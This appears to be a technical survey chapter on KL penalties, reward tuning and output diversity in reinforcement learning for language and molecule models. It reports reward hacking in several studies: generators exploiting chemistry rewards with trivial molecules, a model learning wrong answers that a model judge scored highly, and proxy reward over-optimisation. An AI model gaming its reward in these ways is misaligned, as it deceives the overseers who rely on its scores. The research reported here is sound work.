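To see how much the models had kept from the real songs, the team measured how probable their notes were under the reference model. For a model trained on the music rules alone, with no link to the reference model, the average log-probability fell to −3.65, or a probability of 0.026 per note. That is about 1/38, the probability of each note if the network chose evenly among its 38 options. Under the reference model, then, its notes were close to random, although they may have followed the rules well. The three versions of Sequence Tutor all stayed above this level. G stayed closest to the reference model on this measure, yet more than a quarter of its notes were outside the key, which almost never happened with the reference model. An average log-probability can therefore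 hide a large change in one respect.

In a listening study on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, people compared pairs of melodies and gave 192 ratings. They preferred all three tuned models to the original, and Q and Ψ to G. The study didn't include the model trained on the rules alone, so it supports tuning with these rules but doesn't show whether the penalty made the melodies more pleasant.

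### Where the penalty didn't help

Jaques and colleagues then applied the method to molecules written as strings of characters. The reward combined validity, ease of synthesis, a drug-likeness score called QED, and logP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in oil compared with water. It also penalised unrealistically large rings.

The model exploited this reward by repeatedly producing the one-character molecule "N" (ammonia) or long chains of carbon atoms, which have an unrealistically high logP. The researchers penalised any string that was shorter than every string in the training data, or that had more carbon atoms in a row than any of them. They also used a higher c of 2.85.

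With these changes, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. But average drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple, carbon-rich molecules are more likely to be valid and score well on logP and ease of synthesis. Carbon was also very common in the training data, so the reference model gave it a high probability.

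Staying close to the data did not fix the poor reward. The best policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(reward/β), so staying close to the reference model does little to prevent bad outputs that are likely under that model and favoured by the reward. The researchers had to fix the reward by hand, which was only partly successful.

### REINVENT's target likelihood

Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid such handwritten rules. Their generator, REINVENT, anchors the policy by giving each molecule a target log-probability, which they call the augmented likelihood:

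log P_target(y) = log π₀(y) + σ · S(y)

S is a score between −1 and 1, and σ sets its weight. The policy generates a batch of molecules, and training reduces the squared difference between log P_target(y) and log π(y) for each one, moving the molecule's probability toward its target.

This looks quite different from a KL penalty, but the two are closely related. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of the squared difference is

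2 · average of (log π(y) − log π₀(y) − σ · S(y)) · ∇ log π(y)

Apart from the step size, moving against this gradient is the same as increasing J with R = S and β = 1/σ. REINVENT is therefore another method for seeking the same kind of best policy.

In the main comparison, Olivecrona and colleagues pretrained a network on 1.5 million molecules and then trained it to avoid sulphur. A valid molecule without sulphur scored 1, an invalid string 0 and a molecule with sulphur −1. They compared REINVENT (σ = 2) with two other methods: a plain policy gradient that used only the score, and one that added log π₀ to the weighted score. The table's last three rows are for the sulphur-free molecules.

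| | Reference model | REINVENT | Score only | Score plus log π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 94% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Average molecular weight | 371 | 367 | 585 | 232 |
| Average calculated logP | 3.36 | 3.37 | 11.3 | 3.05 |
| Average rotatable bonds | 5.39 | 5.41 | 30.0 | 2.8 |

The model trained on the score alone learned to write long strings of carbon, which are always valid and contain no sulphur. Adding log π₀ to the reward stopped this but led to small, simple molecules. Like the Q version of *Sequence Tutor*, this reward lacks the −log π term, so the policy that maximises it produces only the molecule with the highest sum of score and log π₀. REINVENT avoided sulphur while barely changing the molecules' other average properties.

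We can check these results against the formula for π\*. Sulphur-free molecules score 2 higher than those with sulphur, so with σ = 2 their odds should rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That would raise their share from 66% to 99%, and the trained model reached 98%.

Another experiment rewarded similarity to Celecoxib, a painkiller, after the team removed it and similar molecules from the pretraining data. With σ = 15, Celecoxib's target log-probability was −19.2 + 15 = −4.2. A close relative with one fewer methyl group had a lower similarity score but was more probable under the reference model, and its target was about −4.1. With nearly equal targets, the two should be about equally common, and after training each made up about a third of the output.

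An anchor can preserve qualities that a reward leaves out, but it can only limit the damage from a reward that favours worse outputs. This is why the anchor worked here but failed to protect drug-likeness in *Sequence Tutor*. The sulphur score was incomplete, but it didn't favour bad molecules over good ones. Two-thirds of the reference model's molecules already contained no sulphur, so the policy only had to drop the others, which takes a divergence of about −log 0.66 = 0.42 nats. The logP reward in *Sequence Tutor*, by contrast, favoured worse molecules.

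In REINVENT's most practical test, Olivecrona and colleagues trained the model to generate molecules that act on a dopamine receptor, with a classifier providing the score. They removed all known active molecules from the pretraining data. Training on the score raised the share of generated molecules that the classifier labelled active from 2% to 96%. The classifier could be wrong about many of these, but the model also generated 7% of a set of known active molecules that were in neither its training data nor the classifier's, up from 0.3% beforehand.

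### Choosing β

A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. Under that policy, raising an output's reward by β multiplies its probability relative to other outputs by e, about 2.72.

This gives a rough check on whether a penalty is too strong. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time. At β = 0.3, the odds of a correct answer can rise by a factor of e^(1/0.3), or 28, so even the best policy solves the problem only 22% of the time. At β = 0.04, the best policy solves it almost every time.

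The right penalty strength also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model, and compares the penalty with replaying correct solutions from earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, where the reference model was already very diverse (a score of 0.91), β = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.931 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, while replay gave 0.557 and 79.7%. On MathIR, β = 0.3 again gave more diversity than replay (0.099 against 0.039), but its pass@8 was only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay.

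A penalty can also work against a secondary goal. If the reference model gives a blockbuster 100 times the probability of an obscure film, the obscure film needs a reward higher by β · log 100, or about 4.6β, to become equally likely. The penalty therefore makes it harder to correct a bias that the reference model learned from its data, such as popularity bias. Jaques and colleagues saw something similar in the G version, whose melodies still included runs of repeated notes, probably because the original model strongly favoured them.

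Instead of fixing β, developers can choose a target divergence and let the software adjust β. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the original PPO paper, describes a simple rule that halves β when the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it when the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. That rule measures the distance from the previous version of the policy. *PowerGenie* (2026), on designing power-converter circuits, uses a smoother rule with a frozen reference model:

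new β = β · exp(α · (KL − target))

If α = 0.1, the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 8 nats, β rises by 22%. A target in nats doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but someone still has to choose it.

Unlike a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model, a penalty for diverging from the previous policy keeps each update small without limiting the total distance the model moves. PPO's clipping has the same effect. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models from scratch, so it has no pretrained reference and instead penalises divergence from the policy that generated the current batch. When correct answers were rare, GRPO's error rose during training without the penalty.

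### Refreshing the reference model

In long runs, the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model can grow until it outweighs the reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this is why standard training on checkable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser, so that training can continue.

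Each reset allows more drift. If training reaches its optimum before every reset, each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(R/β), so i rounds give the same result as using the original reference model with a penalty of β/i. Ten rounds at β = 1 would turn the three-film recommender into the β = 0.1 version, in which the documentary has a probability of 0.912.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference model worked better than choosing a smaller β from the start. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged the results with a separate reward model. With a fixed reference model and a tuned β, a one-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time. Resets raised this to 78.1%, which no fixed β matched.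 Ackermann and colleagues argue that long training between resets leads the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters have little effect on the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate.

Resets didn't always help. For the largest Qwen model in the summarising experiment, they made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%). On general instructions, they were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and slightly worse for two. Resets also need many more training steps.

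### Estimating the divergence

There are several ways to estimate the KL divergence from the tokens the policy generates. With r = π₀(token)/π(token), the three common estimates are

K1 = −log r

K2 = ½ · (log r)²

K3 = r − 1 − log r

According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used K1 for InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human preferences, while *DeepSeekMath* used K3. Both equal the true divergence on average, but K1 can be negative for a single token. K3 is never negative and usually varies less.

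A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct gradient, however. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, where the software treats it as a fixed score, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. The choice can change the direction of the update. In the first section's example, the reference model gave a comedy and a thriller a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gave them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.368, and it rises by 0.198 per unit increase in the comedy's log-odds. The estimates give:

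| Estimate | Average value | Gradient, in the reward | Gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| K3 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and just adds noise. K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model. The thriller has become rare, so its r is 5 and its K3 is 2.39, while the comedy's K3 is 0.14. Training treats these numbers as penalties on the films, so it makes the thriller even rarer. K3 in the loss pushes the policy in the right direction, but in this example twice as hard as it should. K2 in the loss gives the right gradient, even though its average is wrong.

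Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, while training two language models on mathematics in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The results fit this pattern. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and K1 in the loss made many runs unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable.

Of the two stable choices, K1 in the reward produced more accurate models. At β = 0.05, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy over K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Part of it may arise because K3 in the loss can apply a stronger penalty at the same β, and higher β generally lowered accuracy.

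The two gradients for K3 in the table add up to the correct 0.198, so using K3 in both places also works. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later DeepSeek model, describes a correction with a similar effect, which multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. Without this correction, a token that has become very unlikely under the policy but not under the reference model can cause a huge update. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports such spikes with K3 in diffusion language models. Training there was stable with K2 in the loss, as K2's correct gradient would suggest.

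### Why some reasoning models drop the penalty

Some developers now train reasoning models with no KL penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they argue that the penalty is needlessly conservative when a model has to learn long chains of reasoning. Dropping it also saves memory, because there is no reference model to run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

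The argument is strongest when a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from the previous section. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a small language model judged them. They also tried replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient to discourage policies whose reward depends on small details of their parameters. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

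| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty did not help the larger model and limited the smaller one's improvement. When a model judged them, training without a penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, because it learned to produce wrong answers that the judge scored highly. Gradient regularisation did best in every row of the table, although Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a wrong answer if the reward is high over a broad region around that answer.

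The penalty can still be useful when answers are checkable. *Scaling Up RL* found that it helped maintain entropy and stability in long runs. Shah and colleagues found that it stabilised training on answers from an outdated version of the policy, which is common in large systems.

Adding a diversity reward also weakens the case for dropping the penalty. A program may check every answer in a mathematics run, but the diversity score is still a proxy that the policy can exploit. Developers who train for diversity without a penalty therefore need another limit, such as DIVER's rule that only correct answers earn the diversity reward.

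## Why reward training narrows the output, and objectives that prevent it

The previous section's formula for the best policy also predicts how varied its outputs will be. If we divide the formula for one output, a, by the formula for another, b, the constant Z cancels:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to argue that the policy that maximises the objective often lacks diversity. In those cases, even a perfect optimiser would produce a narrow policy.

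### What the objective asks for

Small differences in reward can produce enormous differences in probability. Suppose the reference model gives two summaries the same probability, and a reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the best policy makes the higher-scoring summary 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The policy then almost never produces the lower-scoring summary, although a reader might like it just as much.

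If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct methods. The reference model uses the familiar one 30% of the time and the unusual one 10% of the time, and otherwise gets the problem wrong. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0. With a very small β, the best policy uses the familiar method 75% of the time and the unusual one 25%. Lowering β removes wrong answers, but the familiar method remains three times as common. If the familiar method had started out a thousand times as common, the unusual one would still hardly ever appear.

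When the rarer output has the higher reward, which of the two is more likely after training depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the lower-reward output was about 6.7 times as probable under the reference model. The formula predicts that the higher-reward output becomes the more likely one when β falls below 0.13. In the simulation, this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

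### Making good outputs equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It leaves rewards below a threshold τ alone. Among the outputs at or above τ, it picks an anchor, z, which is the one with the highest probability under the reference model. Each good output y then earns

R̄(y) = R(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

To see what this does, we can put R̄ into the formula for the best policy. Before rescaling, the weight of y is

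π₀(y) · exp(R̄(y)/β) = π₀(y) · exp(R(z)/β) · π₀(z)/π₀(y) = π₀(z) · exp(R(z)/β)

The result doesn't depend on y, so all good outputs are equally likely. The change in reward can be tiny. In the mathematics example, the unusual method needs a bonus of β · log 3, which is 0.11 at β = 0.1 and 0.0011 at β = 0.001.

MARA needs no measure of diversity, so it equalises the probabilities of complete outputs rather than ideas. If there are a thousand ways to write out one method and ten ways to write out another, the first method gets a hundred times the total probability. MARA also gives a bonus to unusual wording, and to padding if the padded answer still reaches the reward threshold τ. It ignores differences in reward above τ.

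In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model produced only one number by the end of all but one of the training runs. That number was usually 1, which the model had preferred before training. With MARA, the model produced both numbers about equally often in many runs.

For a more realistic test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chatbot prompts and tested it on creative questions. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. They did not use the second reward model in the table for training. "Kinds of answer" counts answers that differ in meaning.

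| Training | Training reward | Second reward model | Kinds of answer | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the last row's count is clearly above RLOO's. Ordinary training barely reduced the number of kinds of answer, so this is a weak test of whether MARA prevents collapse. Embedding diversity fell in every trained model.

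In a chemistry experiment, MARA was added to REINVENT, the molecule generator from the previous section. The reward combined binding to a protein with ease of synthesis. On two versions of the task and at two reward thresholds, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules. Results differed a lot between runs, and the molecules were not more varied in structure. On one task, the number of clearly dissimilar molecules fell from 67 to 59.

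### Why common answers pull ahead during training

The ratio argument explains why a rare correct answer stays rare, but not why it would become rarer. In the mathematics example, the best policy uses the unusual method more often than the reference model did. With a reward for correctness, the best policy is also at least as likely as the reference model to solve any given training problem, so its pass@k on those problems can't be lower. If training makes correct answers less varied, the cause must be something other than the best policy.

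Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path training takes. They consider a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i and aᵢ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then the exact gradient changes the ratio of two answers at the rate

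d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The policy samples a common answer more often, so that answer receives more of the updates. In the mathematics example, the average reward is 0.4 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.6. The familiar method gets an update of 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18 and the unusual one only 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06, even though they earn the same reward. If we treat all wrong answers as a single answer and apply the equation repeatedly, the ratio between the two methods grows from 3:1 to 8:1 by the time the policy is 90% accurate, and to 24:1 at 99%.

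Sinha and colleagues' theorem covers only the gradient of the average reward, so it does not establish their conclusion that collapse is inevitable under this objective even with a KL penalty. The penalty adds another term to the gradient, which keeps the ratio at 3:1 at the best policy. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of correct answers shrinks towards zero.

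Random sampling puts rare answers at a further disadvantage, because training can't reinforce a method that is missing from the sampled group. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* similarly argues, from a theoretical analysis, that the training process favours concentration even though rewards for correctness alone do not.

The experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 fits this explanation better than it fits the ratio argument. With equal rewards, the best policy would have kept the starting model's bias toward 1 without strengthening it. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which implies that some settled on 2, the number the starting model produced less often.

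### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the probability of that answer, r(o)/p(o). Taken literally, this gives training nothing to improve, because the average scaled reward is

Σ p(o) · r(o)/p(o) = Σ r(o)

which is the same for every policy that gives each answer some probability. The method works because the software treats the divisor as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. It uses the current value of p(o) but ignores the fact that p(o) would change with the parameters. The policy gradient is then

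Σ p(o) · (r(o)/p(o)) · ∇ log p(o) = Σ r(o) · ∇ log p(o)

The factor p(o) that favoured common answers is gone, leaving the gradient of Σ r(o) · log p(o). This sum is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. In the mathematics example, the two methods would each end up with a probability of 50%.

In practice, the software estimates p(o) from the group. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, five use the familiar method, one uses the unusual method and two are wrong. The familiar answers each earn 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and the unusual one earns 8, so each method receives 8 in total. The group's average reward is 2, so the familiar answers have a negative advantage even though they are correct. A lower limit on the estimated probability keeps rare answers from earning extreme rewards.

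Sinha and colleagues tested this with a small Gemma model on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions. The table shows the share of all valid solutions that each trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some experiments | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

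These gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal task, groups of four answers gave only 17.6%, hardly better than plain GRPO, and larger groups gave between 25.6% and 43.9%, with no clear pattern.

They also report large gains over REINVENT, finding 7,371 high-scoring molecules against 5,695 on one task. But they replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with GRPO as well as adding the scaling, so we can't tell which change helped. On a second task, REINVENT found about one molecule, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues' version found over 5,000 on a task of the same name, so the two set-ups must differ a lot.

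Making probability proportional to reward isn't always desirable. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre answers have rewards of 0.1, the best answer gets only 1/11 of the probability. The method also relies on answers repeating. In a group of eight different essays, each has an estimated probability of 1/8, so the scaling has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, address the second problem by dividing each reward by how crowded the output's neighbourhood is. Three nearly identical images in a group would each keep about a third of their reward, while an isolated image would keep all of it. In a navigation task with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO went to the same region every time. With the scaling, the policy made between 23.6% and 25.8% of its visits to each region. The average reward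 fell from 6.96 to 4.59 because the policy no longer stayed right at the top of one reward peak.

### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

The usual penalty, the reverse KL or KL(π‖π₀), averages over the policy's own outputs, while the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the reference model's. The forward KL therefore penalises the policy much more for abandoning outputs that the reference model produces. For example, if the reference model recommends a comedy or a thriller with equal probability and the policy cuts the thriller to 0.1%, the reverse KL is about 0.69 nats, which is the most it can reach even if the thriller disappears. The forward KL is about 2.76 nats and grows without limit as the thriller becomes rarer.

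In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore attribute diversity collapse to the reverse KL. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the starting model attempt each training problem eight times. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for stronger models) go into a "mastered" set. On the remaining problems, the policy trains on the reward with no penalty. On the mastered set, it trains only to stay close to the starting model, using either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a more symmetric measure.

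Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries and tested on Bird, which resembles the training data, and Spider, which covers other databases. The first column for each dataset gives accuracy when the model always chooses the most probable token.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
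| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Forward and reverse KL gave almost the same pass@16 on Bird, but DPH-RL did better on tasks further from the training data. On six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training, the starting model averaged 60.4% with repeated attempts. After training, the forward KL version scored 61.0% and the reverse KL version 48.5%.

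This looks more like protection against forgetting than a general gain in variety. The forward KL loss trains the policy to reproduce stored answers from the starting model, which Li, Zhou and colleagues compare to rehearsal. DPH-RL therefore changes the direction of the penalty, rehearses old answers and treats easy problems separately, all at once. Applying the Jensen–Shannon version to every problem raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the starting model, but lowered accuracy with one answer to 57.4%, below GRPO.

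GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the usual account of the two directions. They point out that it comes from fitting distributions that are too simple for the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target whichever direction it uses. They also derive the best policy for an average reward with a forward KL penalty:

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

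Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards again keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, so a rare correct answer stays rare. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that both directions of the KL divergence tend to concentrate the policy under common settings.

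The formula gives the forward KL an advantage when rewards differ. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.01, the best policy under the forward KL makes the higher-reward output 20 times as likely as the other, compared with 22,000 times under the reverse KL. The lower-reward output keeps about 5% of the probability. At β = 0.001, the ratio rises to 200:1, so the forward KL still concentrates the policy, but far less than the reverse KL does.

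Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also argue for the forward KL. Their method assigns each answer in a group a target share that increases with its reward, and trains the policy to match those shares. On hard optimisation puzzles, the average quality of its solutions was 43.9%, against 40.1% for GRPO. But for stability they replaced the forward KL with the squared difference between the target shares and the policy's shares. A squared difference is the same in both directions, so this result doesn't show which direction of the KL is better.

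A decisive experiment would apply each direction to the same problems, with and without rehearsal, and compare the variety of correct answers at equal accuracy. β would need to be tuned separately for each version, because its values aren't comparable between the two formulas. For now, the evidence for rehearsing old answers is stronger than that for either direction.

### Counting the ways to be right

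Pass@k doesn't measure how many methods a model has kept, so *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (October 2026) introduces MODEBENCH, a benchmark that does. It has five kinds of task, including colouring graphs, writing Python and planning with limited ingredients. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it is, so no other model has to judge whether two answers differ.

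The benchmark's diversity score is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

diversity = 1 − Σ q²

Here q is each solution's share of the correct answers. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give a score of 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. The score uses only correct answers, so it doesn't rise just because a model becomes more accurate.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of the five tasks, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 cases. In Python, the starting model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

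Large commercial models also repeat their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, solved a set of graph problems correctly on all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. On a Python problem, 512 attempts produced only one to four of several hundred possible solutions. Seven such models averaged a diversity of 0.23 on problems they nearly always solved, while the most diverse small model scored 0.57 but solved only 27% of its problems. These comparisons can't show that reinforcement fine-tuning caused the repetition, because the researchers couldn't test the commercial models before and after that training. One simple remedy is to combine answers from two different models, which tend to settle on different solutions.

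The paper's own training method, Re:Max, stores one example of each new correct solution the policy finds for a training problem. Later updates train the policy to reproduce the stored examples, with equal weight for each solution, so the policy trains as much on a solution it found once as on one it found a thousand times. This has much the same effect as inverse probability scaling, but it also works for solutions that the policy no longer samples.

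Averaged over the five tasks, Re:Max raised a half-billion-parameter model's pass@8 by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO and nearly doubled its effective number of solutions. Part of this came from the extra training on stored answers. To isolate the effect of equal weights, the researchers compared Re:Max with a version that practised solutions in proportion to how often the policy found them. On graph colouring, equal weighting added about 0.6 solutions per problem and 6.6 percentage points of pass@8. Across all five tasks, it improved variety but made no overall difference to accuracy.

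The extra solutions also helped when a problem changed. The researchers generated eight answers to each problem and then altered it, for example by removing an ingredient. The models trained with replay were more likely to have produced an answer that still worked.

### Losing whole families of ideas

A model can also keep its wording varied while its ideas narrow. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, described a model that suggests improvements to software, such as Alibaba's recommender. It learned from past code changes, then trained with GRPO on the scores of a verifier, a second model that predicts whether a change will help. During the GRPO training, measures of variety among the underlying methods got worse by 18–29%, while measures of wording changed by only 2–8%.

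Training with a more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. With verifiers that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time, the most common family of methods made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the resulting ideas, respectively. Rebalancing the training data across families made little difference.

This is close to the unequal-reward case of the ratio argument. Changing a recommender's loss function often brings a quick gain, so the verifier correctly scores such ideas highly. A more radical change might bring a larger gain after several rounds of work, but it scores lower at first. A verifier that measures immediate gains more accurately will therefore favour quick changes more consistently.

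Zou and colleagues reduce the reward of ideas from families that usually score well, except for the best idea from each family in the group. They also label each idea with its family, so the policy can learn to choose between families directly. The table shows results on a public benchmark of improvements to a small language model's training code, with eight suggestions per case. A hit means at least one of the eight suggestions belonged to the right family.

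| Training | Cases with a hit | Different families | Share of the largest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 78.3% | 3.68 | 41.5% |
| GRPO | 69.6% | 3.00 | 62.1% |
| GRPO with the corrected reward and labels | 91.3% | 3.79 | 33.5% |

The percentages in the second column match 18, 16 and 21 hits in 23 cases, so they differ by only a few hits. The correction had a smaller effect at Alibaba, where engineers could test the ideas by training the real system. The share of prompts with a successful idea among the top three rose from 79% to 83%, and the share whose top idea succeeded rose from 68% to 69%.

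### Can reward training widen what a model solves?

Li, Zhou and colleagues found both outcomes when they trained two models on mathematics. They averaged results over seven benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO lowered this average from 55.1% to 51.8%, although single-attempt accuracy rose by about one percentage point. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised the average from 65.4% to 67.7%, and the Jensen–Shannon version of DPH-RL raised it to 70.7%.

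Qwen's gains were mostly on easier benchmarks. GRPO raised its score from 87.5% to 97.5% on AMC23, a set of school competition problems. On two harder sets from the AIME competition, its score fell from 63.3% to 56.6% on one and from 56.7% to 50.0% on the other. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so each drop amounts to two problems and could be due to chance.

A change in pass@k also reflects the balance between problems a model learns to solve and problems it loses the ability to solve. In tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, models trained without a penalty or with the reverse KL solved only about 85% of the problems the starting model could solve. They also solved some it had missed, so pass@k could have risen or fallen.

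A higher pass@k after training doesn't prove that the model can solve problems the starting model never could. If the starting model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, it has a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 96%. This is a gain for anyone limited to 64 attempts, but the starting model would probably have found a solution within a few thousand.

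Theory suggests that reinforcement learning should produce some new solutions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a very small language model that has to find routes through a network. Supervised training mostly teaches the model which steps occurred together in the examples. Under reinforcement learning, it also tries routes that weren't in the examples and learns from the ones that work. The analysis also predicts that the variety of its outputs keeps falling even after the model solves every training problem. A KL penalty slows this decline but can reduce accuracy.

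The case for exploration is therefore stronger than the case for simply training longer. Li, Zhou and colleagues saw diversity collapse late in training with both plain GRPO and the reverse KL. Replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy lets long runs continue, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the familiar method has gone from three times to 24 times as common as the unusual one, the new reference model starts at 24:1, and the KL penalty then preserves that ratio. Longer training is more likely to help if it also brings back rare solutions, for example through balanced replay or a reward for using different methods.

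## How much optimisation a proxy reward can bear

Longer training also makes it easier to over-optimise a proxy reward. To find the point where true quality starts to fall, researchers need a second score to treat as the truth, but collecting human judgements throughout many training runs would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges.

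### A gold model in place of people

The stand-in, called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues treated its score as an answer's true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. After setting aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing, they used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

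They optimised the proxy score with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with best-of-n, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

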